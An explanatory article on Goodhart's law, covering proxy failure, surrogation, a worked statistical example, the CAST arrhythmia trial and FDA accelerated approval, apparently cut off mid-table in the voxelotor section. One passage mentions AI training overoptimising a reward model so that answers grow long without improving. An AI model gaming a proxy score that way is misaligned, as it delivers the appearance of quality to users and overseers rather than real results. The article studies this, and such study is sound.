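# When a proxy replaces the condition it measures: Goodhart's law in medicine and AI

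## How a measure comes to stand in for a condition

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it about monetary policy in 1975, and people have since applied it to school tests, hospital waiting times, drug trials and the training of AI systems. Decision-makers often can't easily observe what they care about, such as whether a patient will survive or whether a chatbot's medical advice is good, so they act on a measure that usually correlates with it. This often works well, but sometimes the measure keeps improving after what they care about has stopped improving.

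Parents of a feverish child can't see an infection, so they take the child's temperature. The temperature is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people act on in place of something harder to observe. The underlying condition is what the parents want to know, which is how ill the child is. Divergence is a change in the proxy without a matching change in the underlying condition, as when paracetamol lowers the child's temperature within an hour or two but leaves the infection unchanged.

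Suppose a hospital wants software that predicts which feverish children have a serious infection. The developers need past cases that show which children had one, but the records may show only whether a doctor prescribed antibiotics. If the developers use prescriptions instead, these become the label, the recorded outcome that they train the algorithm to predict. A label is also a proxy, and this one depends on doctors' prescribing habits as well as on whether the child has a bacterial infection.

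Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that people use proxies instead of measuring the real thing because choosing among options means ranking them on a single scale, and whoever builds the scale has limited time and money. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they print it, but that information arrives years too late. Similarly, a six-month drug trial can't measure five-year survival. Braganza thinks the dangers of proxies deserve study because people mostly can't give them up.

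### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Smith

In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, the reprint of his 1975 paper, called the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted without naming its origin, central banks wanted to control inflation, and each picked a monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in the economy) to guide policy. They usually chose the one that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash could explain some of that, but the breakdowns looked worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen.

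At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated this as a law: an observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The reposted account describes the law as a humorous aside based on limited observation and no deeper theory. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart says he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

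Manheim (2018) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point before Goodhart. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Goodhart's remark covers only one of these two harms. Campbell used school tests as an example. When scores become the aim of teaching, they lose their value as information and the teaching suffers too.

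The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier than Goodhart's version but less careful, because he said only that statistical regularities *tend* to break down. Strathern's "target" covers anything people aim at, while a performance target is more narrowly a required level of a proxy, such as the rule that English emergency departments should see 95% of patients within four hours.

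In 1995, the British economist Peter Smith listed unintended effects of publishing performance data on public services. One, which he called measure fixation, is putting effort into the reported measure instead of the purpose it serves. Smith listed misrepresentation of the data as a separate effect, and he was right to, because a clinic can report every number honestly and still have spent the week on the wrong patients.

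### Mistaking the measure for the thing

Surrogation differs from measure fixation in that it concerns what people believe rather than where they put their effort. It is the psychological tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing measured. For example, a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction comes to think that the survey score *is* customer satisfaction.

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) introduced the term and tested the idea in two experiments. Participants acted as managers of a firm that tracked its strategy through performance measures. The measures captured the strategy imperfectly, so a choice that maximised a measure could work against the strategy. Some participants were paid according to a single measure of a strategic aim, and others according to several measures of the same aim. Those paid on a single measure were more likely to act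 as though that measure were the strategy.

Money alone does not explain the tendency, which persisted when the experimenters removed the incentive and even when they changed the pay so that participants earned less by maximising the measure. Choi and colleagues suggest attribute substitution, an idea from the psychology of judgment. A person faced with a hard question (does this serve the strategy?) answers an easier one (does this raise the score?) without noticing the swap. A plausible interpretation of the result, though not a finding, is that using several measures makes the swap easier to notice, because two measures of one aim will sometimes disagree, making it clear that neither is the aim itself.

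*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports a separate online experiment in which 80 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers played the role of managers. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on fixed pay. There was no clear difference between firms with controlling and flexible cultures, but with only about twenty people in each of the four conditions, this is weak evidence that culture has no effect. The paper also describes a second study by Choi, Hecht and Tayler, in which helping to choose a strategy reduced surrogation, while only discussing the strategy did not reliably reduce it. These findings come from experiments on business decisions, so applying them to a hospital ward is an extrapolation.

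Still, if surrogation does happen on wards, it changes what to look for. Gaming means deliberately improving a measure without improving the underlying condition, which requires knowing that the two are different. Someone who surrogates has lost sight of that difference and may be sincere.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

A proxy can also fail when everyone involved is clear-headed and honest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. Its examples involve wind speeds, classrooms and cobras, but each mechanism has a clear clinical counterpart.

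In the regressional variant, selecting for a high proxy also selects for error. Suppose a clinic takes one blood-pressure reading from each of a thousand people and calls back the fifty with the highest readings. Some of the fifty have high blood pressure. Others had just run up the stairs or were measured with a cuff that reads high. When a nurse repeats the readings, the group's average falls, though nobody has been treated. The same effect may explain some of Goodhart's own evidence. If a central bank picks the monetary aggregate with the best record out of several, luck will have contributed to that record, and the aggregate will tend to do worse afterwards even if nobody uses it to guide policy.

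In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds across the ordinary range of a measure fails at the extremes. A slow resting pulse usually goes with fitness, but the people with the very slowest pulses in a town will include some who are far from fit. They have heart block, which means their hearts no longer conduct electrical signals properly. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this kind of failure can arise. An analyst may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary data, or the process that generates the data may change past some boundary, as it does with heart block. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than regressional error.

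The causal variant begins when the decision-maker moves from selecting to intervening. Paracetamol lowers a feverish child's temperature without treating the infection, so the reading is no longer much of a guide to the infection. The parents may understand this perfectly, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the causal variant requires no uncertainty or mistaken belief. The same gap between moving a marker and helping a patient was central to the CAST trial, which tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) sketches a counterpart in AI training, where using a scoring model that has learned to credit long answers can produce length without quality. This is one route to overoptimisation, which means training past the point at which a rising score still brings better results.

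Only the adversarial variant needs a second party, somebody whose aims differ from the decision-maker's and who acts on the measure. A clinic whose funding depends on its patients' recorded blood pressure can take three readings and write down the lowest. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who already had different aims from people whose aims changed because the decision-maker paid for the measure. They call the second case a cobra effect, after the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. The clinic is an example of the cobra effect, since without the payment it would have no reason to prefer the lowest reading.

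So only one of the four variants can involve cheating. Competition can also corrupt a measure even when nobody cheats. Braganza describes a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which researchers who publish more pass on their methods to more successors. Less rigorous methods that produce more papers become dominant, although no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives. The same could happen among hospitals if they copy whichever of their neighbours has the best figures.

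### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show how much of the trouble arises with no cheating at all, and how much cheating adds. Let V be how ill a patient really is, and let M be a symptom score that a clinic uses to decide who sees a specialist first. The score is illness plus error:

M = V + E

V and E are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero represents the average patient, and higher numbers mean more illness.

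Take the patients who score 4. How ill are they, on average? For normal quantities the expected V at a given score is the score multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from V:

expected V = 4 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 2

On average, half of the high score is illness and half is luck, so a clinic that takes a score of 4 at face value overestimates illness by a factor of two. The clinic still hasn't chosen its patients badly, because they are much more ill than average and more ill than the patients who score 3, whose expected V is 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid the regressional effect with an inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* rates it the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"). Both claims can be true. The error stays in the score, but anyone who knows the two variances can halve the score and get the right average.

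A second score with its own independent error would help further. If the average of the two scores is 4, the expected V rises to about 2.7, because averaging partly cancels the errors but leaves the contribution of illness unchanged. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) suggests combining proxies for roughly this reason, as a direction for future work.

Now let some patients learn which answers raise the score. Each of them adds 2 to M and is no more ill than before. Suppose that they are one patient in ten, and that they are neither sicker nor healthier than the rest to begin with. A patient who scores 4 may be an honest 4, with an expected V of 2, or may be a 2 with 2 added, with an expected V of 1. The bell curve makes an honest score of 2 about twenty times as common as an honest score of 4 (the exact ratio is e³, or 20.1). So the coached patients,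 10% of everybody, make up 69% of those who score 4:

0.1 × 20.1 / (0.1 × 20.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.69

expected V = 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 1.31

| Share of all patients who add 2 | Their share among patients scoring 4 | Expected V at a score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1% | 17% | 1.83 |
| 10% | 69% | 1.31 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

When one patient in ten is coached, the number of patients scoring around 4 nearly triples and the average score in the whole population rises by 0.2, although nobody is any more ill. The distortion is concentrated among high scores, where the clinic makes its decisions. The correlation between score and illness across all patients falls only from 0.71 to 0.65, so an analyst who checked only that figure might well conclude that the score was fine.

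The last row of the table, where every patient adds 2, is in one way harmless, even though it looks the worst. The ranking of patients doesn't change, and the clinic can subtract 2 from every score. Inflation does harm when only some patients do it, because the clinic can't tell an honest 4 from an inflated 2, and the honest patient waits longer.

The result in this example depends heavily on the bell curves. Even without coaching, the correlation between M and V falls to about 0.27 among patients who score above 4, yet expected illness keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination benign. They also give a general formula for two normal quantities that may depend on each other. If a is the variance of the condition, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance (how far they move together), then at high scores expected V grows as the score times (a + c)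 / (a + b + 2c), which is one half when a and b are 1 and c is 0. They state the result for a condition that varies more than its error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. If the error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with the condition, a + c can be negative, and then patients with higher scores are on average less ill.

Errors do more damage when they have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors turn up far more often than a bell curve allows. For example, people entering weights into charts sometimes misplace a decimal point, so a search for the heaviest patients in the hospital will turn up a good many typing mistakes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an independent error and shows that the effect is mild when the errors follow a bell curve. When the errors have sufficiently heavy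 tails, proxy and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores, so that pushing the proxy further does harm.

Under their rough rule for such errors, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive when the overall correlation is 0.9, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and construct a case in which the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises. They say that researchers still have to study, among other things, whether real measures have errors like these.

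### Choosing, deciding and coming apart

People often treat three separate events in the clinic example as one. First, the clinic chose a score that contains error. Second, it used the score to decide who sees the specialist. Third, some patients' scores later rose while their illness stayed the same.

Every proxy is imperfect, so choosing an imperfect one is not in itself a failure. Temperature is different from illness, for example, but that is no argument against thermometers. A good objection has to name a better measure that the clinic could have had, or show that the proxy's error does serious harm in the cases where it occurs. Such an objection can be serious from the first day. Software that learned from antibiotic prescriptions, for instance, will reproduce doctors' habits even if nobody games it and nothing changes after launch.

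A proxy can influence a decision to different degrees. A doctor who looks at the score and then examines the patient treats the score as one piece of evidence. If a rule instead sends everyone who scores above 4, and nobody else, to a specialist, no one is in a position to notice when a score is inflated. The rule also gives patients a reason to inflate their scores.

Divergence is a change over time in how well a proxy tracks a condition. A laboratory can shift every reading overnight by switching to a new test kit, even if no rule depends on the readings. A proxy can also be used to make decisions for years and still track the condition. Proving that a measure was crude when adopted, or that it had too much power, therefore doesn't prove divergence. Proving divergence requires figures for both the proxy and the condition from before and after the change.

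## Extra heartbeats and sudden death: the CAST trial

People who survive a heart attack often have ventricular premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers. Many patients don't notice them, but doctors in the 1980s tried to get rid of them because survivors who had many were more likely to die suddenly. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier research in which patients with more than ten extra beats an hour had a fourfold higher death rate.

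Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very well. *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), by Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health, explains that doctors linked the beats to a higher risk of sudden death, so they reasoned that drugs that removed the beats should lower the risk. They were using the count of extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a marker that replaces a clinical endpoint, which directly measures how patients feel, function or survive.

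*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that by April 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. US regulators had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to people who had extra beats and no symptoms. Nobody had shown that this saved lives. Echt and colleagues list several earlier studies that had failed to show that such drugs reduce sudden death in the long run. Even so, many doctors thought it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo, because they believed the drugs obviously worked.

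### Who entered the trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a pilot study of 500 patients in 1982. According to the trial record on Veeva, a clinical-trials website, the study tested whether drugs could safely suppress extra heartbeats but was too small to show any effect on deaths. The full Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began enrolling patients in 1987.

According to the institute's own account, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, eligible patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder, with mild symptoms or none. Their ejection fraction, the share of blood that the main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat, had to be 55% or lower if the heart attack was less than 90 days old, and 40% or lower if it was older.

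Eligible patients then went through a run-in phase, in which doctors looked for a drug that suppressed their extra beats. All the patients took a drug in this phase and knew it. To continue, a patient had to tolerate a drug and have at least 80% fewer extra beats and at least 90% fewer short runs of fast beats while taking it. By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase and 1,727 (75%) had passed. The investigators randomly assigned each patient who passed to either the drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

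Because of the run-in, nobody could blame a bad result on the drugs failing to suppress the beats. The run-in also meant that both the drug group and the placebo group consisted of patients who had responded to treatment, which prevented a misleading comparison between patients who responded and those who didn't. The investigators later found that patients whose beats were easy to suppress were about 40% less likely to die or have a cardiac arrest from a rhythm disturbance than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor in ordinary practice would therefore have seen the patients who responded outlive the others, and could easily have credited the drug.

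### Deaths in the two reports

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data, and the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide. They published their first results that August and the final results in 1991.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 report: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths plus nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
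| **1991 report: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

*Preliminary report* (1989) found that, over an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as patients on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). They were 3.6 times as likely to die from an arrhythmia or have a cardiac arrest. Based on the final totals in Journal Watch (1991), the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) gives the final number of arrhythmic deaths.

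The third rows in the two halves of the table count different things, because only the 1989 row includes people who survived a cardiac arrest. Later accounts are sometimes imprecise about what was counted. Fleming and DeMets describe the 1989 figures, 33 and 9, as sudden deaths alone. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming write in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (2020) that the drugs tripled the death rate, which overstates the increase in deaths from all causes.

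Rhythm disturbances don't account for all of the extra deaths. In the final data, 17 patients on the drugs died of other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, compared with 5 on placebo. Causes unrelated to the heart killed 3 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo.

The result surprised specialists. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, note that the drug companies already had data on more than 3,000 patients, with no sign of such a danger. The danger was probably missed because sudden death is common after a heart attack, so without a placebo group, each death looks like a result of the disease. Pratt and Moye also note that the placebo group had unusually few arrhythmic deaths, so chance may have exaggerated the ratio somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the final data, which included more patients, the ratio for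 deaths from any cause was still about 2.4.

The third drug in the trial, moricizine, had shown no clear excess of deaths by 1989, so the investigators continued with it alone as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they recruited patients at higher risk, allowed a higher dose and compared the drug with placebo from the first days of treatment. They stopped this trial early too, because too many patients on moricizine died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit was unlikely. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of a rhythm disturbance in the long-term phase. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (p = 0.40), so the evidence that moricizine was harmful comes from the first two weeks.

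### Predicting death and preventing it

A marker can predict death and respond to a drug without showing whether the drug saves lives. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Extra beats predict death if they are more common among the patients who later die, which researchers can establish by following untreated patients. But extra beats can stand in for death in a drug trial only if the drug's effect on them reflects its whole effect on survival, and following untreated patients can't establish that.

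Heart damage may cause the extra beats and the fatal rhythm separately, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the damage untreated. This would explain why the drugs failed to help, but not why they killed people, because patients on a useless drug should die at the same rate as patients on placebo.

So the drugs must also have affected survival in another way. The usual suggestion is that they slowed the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Normally the signal dies out because the muscle behind it hasn't recovered yet. But if the signal slowly crosses a part of the heart that is short of blood, the muscle behind may have recovered by the time the signal emerges. The signal can then circle back and set off a dangerously fast rhythm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the likely mechanism in CAST. It also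 notes that flecainide weakens the heart's contraction, which may help to explain the deaths from shock.

The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive but indirect. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes experiments in which flecainide provoked rhythm disturbances at ordinary treatment concentrations in dogs whose hearts were acutely short of blood, but only at concentrations about 20 times higher in dogs with healed heart attacks. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs in CAST multiplied the risk by 8.7 after non-Q-wave heart attacks and by 1.7 after Q-wave ones, and takes this as a sign that the drugs interact with poor blood supply more than with scar tissue. But this is a comparison of subgroups, and the investigators still called the mechanism unknown in their final report in 1991.

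We also can't tell from CAST whether extra beats ever cause death. Suppressing them may have saved some patients while the drugs killed more. Some invented numbers show how this could happen.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 heart attack survivors, half have mild heart damage and half have severe damage. A drug removes 80% of the extra beats in every patient. Removing them prevents a quarter of the deaths that would otherwise occur, but in each half the drug also causes a fatal rhythm in 50 patients who would have lived without it.

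| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Extra beats per hour, mild damage | 10 | 2 |
| Extra beats per hour, severe damage | 40 | 8 |
| Deaths among 1,000 with mild damage | 20 | 20 − 5 + 50 = 65 |
| Deaths among 1,000 with severe damage | 60 | 60 − 15 + 50 = 95 |
| Deaths among all 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 160 (8%) |

The marker improves in every patient and the death rate doubles. In percentage points, the change in mortality is the sum of the drug's effect through the beats and its effect by every other path:

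−1 + 5 = +4

The beat count reflects only the first term. It still predicts death among patients who take the drug. Those with 2 extra beats an hour die less often (6.5%) than those with 8 (9.5%), so a doctor who saw only treated patients would have no reason to doubt the count.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a situation in which a treatment improves the marker but worsens the outcome, even though a better marker normally goes with a better outcome, and gives the arrhythmia drugs as its example. Randomising patients does not rule it out. As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains, randomisation decides who gets the drug, but something unmeasured can still influence both the marker and the outcome. A causal effect of the marker on the outcome does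 not rule out the paradox either, because the effect may be too small. In the example, no effect would be large enough, because preventing all 80 original deaths would not make up for the 100 that the drug causes.

Like encainide and flecainide, other heart drugs have improved a proxy while increasing deaths. Fleming and DeMets describe quinidine, an older drug for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. In pooled trials, 50% of patients on quinidine still had a normal rhythm after a year, compared with 25% of those not taking it, but mortality was 2.9% with the drug and 0.8% without it. In heart failure, milrinone made the heart pump more blood and let patients exercise longer, but 29% of patients taking it died, compared with 23% on placebo.

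DeMets and colleagues give a milder case from cancer treatment. Across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, the effect on tumour shrinkage was only modestly correlated with the effect on survival (0.57, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89). Shrinkage is therefore an imperfect substitute for survival, even though patients whose tumours shrink live longer than patients whose tumours don't.

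### How far the result reaches

Nothing in CAST suggests gaming. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, and most doctors who prescribed them expected to save lives. Maloney says that journal advertisements had played down the risk that the drugs could cause rhythm disturbances. That is a serious charge, but it concerns the drugs' dangers, and the marker could mislead doctors without anyone falsifying a heart recording. CAST fits Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant, in which intervening on the proxy breaks its relationship with the goal. It isn't clearly a case of surrogation, because the doctors knew that extra beats and death were different things but were mistaken about how one affected the other.

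The trial also studied a particular group of patients. Most had had a heart attack within the previous month, many had weakened hearts, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Karakasis and colleagues argue that doctors have since stretched the result to almost anyone with structural heart disease. Flecainide remains a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation in people whose hearts are otherwise healthy, and several observational studies found no excess of deaths in selected patients with stable coronary disease. These studies can't establish that the drug is safe for such patients, because doctors chose who got it. One found worse outcomes with drugs of flecainide's class than with sotalol in patients with obstructed coronary arteries.

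### A marker that held up

Markers can still be useful, despite the result of CAST. LDL cholesterol, which is carried by low-density lipoprotein particles, contributes to the deposits that narrow arteries. Doctors now rely on it as a marker when they prescribe statins, which lower it, but in the mid-1990s cholesterol had a rather poor record as a marker.

Fleming and DeMets cite a pooled analysis of 50 trials of diets, hormones and various drugs. On average, these treatments lowered cholesterol by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall deaths by 1%. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* cites this as an increase in mortality. A 1% rise is closer to no effect than to harm, but it gave doctors little reason to prescribe the treatments.

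By contrast, in a trial of the statin simvastatin in Scandinavian heart patients, cholesterol fell by 25% and deaths from all causes fell by 30%. Fleming and DeMets called it the first major study of a cholesterol-lowering drug to show a strong overall benefit on mortality, but they left open whether the lower cholesterol was the reason. In 2018, NIH wrote that many drugs that lower cholesterol also lower the risk of stroke, heart attack or even early death.

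Doctors can trust LDL as a measure of whether a statin is working because there is a plausible path from LDL to blocked arteries and, more importantly, because researchers counted deaths as well as measuring cholesterol. With that evidence, a doctor can check a statin's effect with a blood test instead of waiting to see who has a heart attack. Until CAST, doctors had no such evidence about deaths for drugs that suppress extra heartbeats.

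Blood pressure became an accepted proxy in the same way. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, observes that lowering it does not immediately make patients feel better, but that trials had amply shown it reduces heart attacks and strokes. DeMets and colleagues accept it as a validated marker for blood-pressure drugs, but add that validation applies to a drug or a class of drugs, and may not carry over even to another drug in the same class if that drug has harmful effects of its own. The hormones and fibrates in the older trials lowered cholesterol too, and a doctor could not have learned from a blood test whether they would help a patient live longer.

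## Haemoglobin and amyloid: drugs approved on a marker

In 1992, a year after the final CAST report, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to approve some drugs on evidence from a marker alone. People with HIV were dying while they waited for trials to finish, and the new route, called accelerated approval, gave them drugs before anyone knew whether those drugs prolonged life. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) sets out the conditions. The disease must be serious and have few existing treatments, and the drug must improve a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit that patients would notice. The manufacturer must then run a trial to confirm that benefit. If the trial confirms it, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If not, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

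"Reasonably likely" is a lower standard than the one LDL cholesterol meets, because nobody needs to have shown that changing the marker helps patients. How much lower depends on who is judging. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. People with this muscle-wasting disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that muscles need. Key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of its normal level to predict a benefit. It reached less than 1% in the trials, but the FDA approved the drug.

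### The record of accelerated approval

The pathway's defenders have good examples. It gave patients early access to HIV drugs and to imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck credits the pathway with bringing the cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

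A recent approval went much as the pathway's designers intended. In December 2024 the FDA approved a combination that included Pfizer's drug Braftovi for one form of advanced colorectal cancer, because it shrank tumours. Pfizer later reported that patients given the combination in the same trial had a 51% lower risk of death than those on standard chemotherapy, and the FDA converted the approval to full approval.

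The overall record is more mixed. The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. Half of them converted to full approval, in a median of 3.2 years, and about 200 drugs are now on the market under the pathway. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were past the trials' original completion dates. One reason for delay is that patients who can get the drug on prescription are less willing to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. The manufacturer may not be in a hurry either, since it can already sell the drug and a failed trial could end the sales.

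Congress addressed the delays in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The act lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way when it approves a drug, and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail. Manufacturers must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. In guidance issued by 2025, the FDA said that a trial counts as under way if it has started to enrol patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date. It also said that the prescribing information must describe what remains uncertain about the benefit. For cancer drugs, the FDA now prefers randomised trials to trials in which everyone takes the drug. A manufacturer can use one randomised trial for both early approval and confirmation, as Pfizer did.

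Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the average time to full approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. If the analysts grouped the drugs by date of approval, some of this improvement only reflects shorter follow-up, because a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have taken nine years to be fully approved or withdrawn.

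A drug can win full approval without evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Among cancer drugs that won accelerated approval in 2013–2017 for delaying tumour growth and later won full approval, a third had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Some of these drugs may still help, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a difference in survival.

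In February 2021, the FDA approved melphalan flufenamide for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, after tumours responded in about a quarter of patients in a trial with no comparison group. In the confirmatory trial of 495 patients, the cancer took a median of 6.8 months to progress with the drug and 4.9 months with pomalidomide, an existing treatment. But median survival was shorter with the drug, at 19.8 months compared with 25.0 for pomalidomide. Chance could explain the difference in survival, since the estimated 10% increase in the risk of death had a confidence interval from a 15% reduction to a 44% increase. However, the manufacturer had to show a benefit, and this result did not show one. The manufacturer contested the withdrawal of approval, which took seven months under the new procedure. Contested withdrawals of two other drugs had taken 11 and 30 months under the old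 one.

A marker can make trials faster but fail to show a drug's harms, as it did in CAST. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite bevacizumab, which delayed the progression of breast cancer at first but did not lengthen survival, partly because more patients died from the treatment. The same problem arose with voxelotor, a drug for sickle-cell disease, but the harm was much harder to recognise in that disease.

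### Voxelotor and the haemoglobin count

Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. People with sickle-cell disease inherit a faulty form that sticks together in long chains after releasing its oxygen. The chains bend the cells into a stiff sickle shape. Sickled cells break down early, which causes anaemia. They also block small blood vessels, which causes attacks of severe pain called crises, damages organs and shortens lives.

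Voxelotor makes haemoglobin hold oxygen more tightly. Haemoglobin carrying oxygen doesn't form chains, so fewer cells sickle, fewer break down and the haemoglobin level rises. Doctors had reason to hope that fewer blocked vessels would follow.

The main trial, HOPE, randomly assigned 274 patients aged 12 to 65 to a full dose, a lower dose or a placebo. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2025), 51% of patients on the full dose and 7% on placebo had a haemoglobin response, meaning a rise of more than 1 gram per decilitre (g/dL) by week 24. Patients had 2.4 crises a year on the full dose and 2.8 on placebo, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug caused the difference.

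The FDA granted voxelotor accelerated approval in 2019, and the European Union authorised it in 2022. Patients also showed some sign of feeling better. In Howard, Ataga and colleagues (2021), *Voxelotor in adolescents and adults with sickle cell disease (HOPE)*, 74% of patients on the full dose had improved moderately or very much after 72 weeks, compared with 47% on placebo. These ratings covered only 53 of the 90 patients on the full dose and 51 of the 92 on placebo, so patients who did badly may be missing.

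The confirmatory trial that the FDA required, HOPE Kids 2, began in November 2020, a year after the approval. It enrolled 236 children aged 2 to 14 whose blood flowed unusually fast through the arteries of the brain, a sign of higher stroke risk. Its main outcome was the speed of that blood flow, so the trial was meant to confirm a benefit predicted by one marker by measuring another. Crises were a secondary outcome. A separate trial, RESOLVE, tested whether the drug healed leg ulcers in 88 patients aged 12 or over.

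| | HOPE: drug | HOPE: placebo | HOPE Kids 2: drug | HOPE Kids 2: placebo | RESOLVE: drug | RESOLVE: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 90 | 92 | 120 | 116 | 45 | 43 |
| Haemoglobin response at week 24 | 51% | 7% | 43% | 9% | – | – |
| Average change in haemoglobin, g/dL | +1.1 | −0.1 | – | – | +1.9 | 0.0 |
| Patients with a pain crisis | 76% | 79% | 59% | 38% | 42% | 26% |
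| Deaths in the randomised period | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The HOPE columns show only the full dose and placebo. The average changes in haemoglobin are for week 24 in HOPE and week 12 in RESOLVE.

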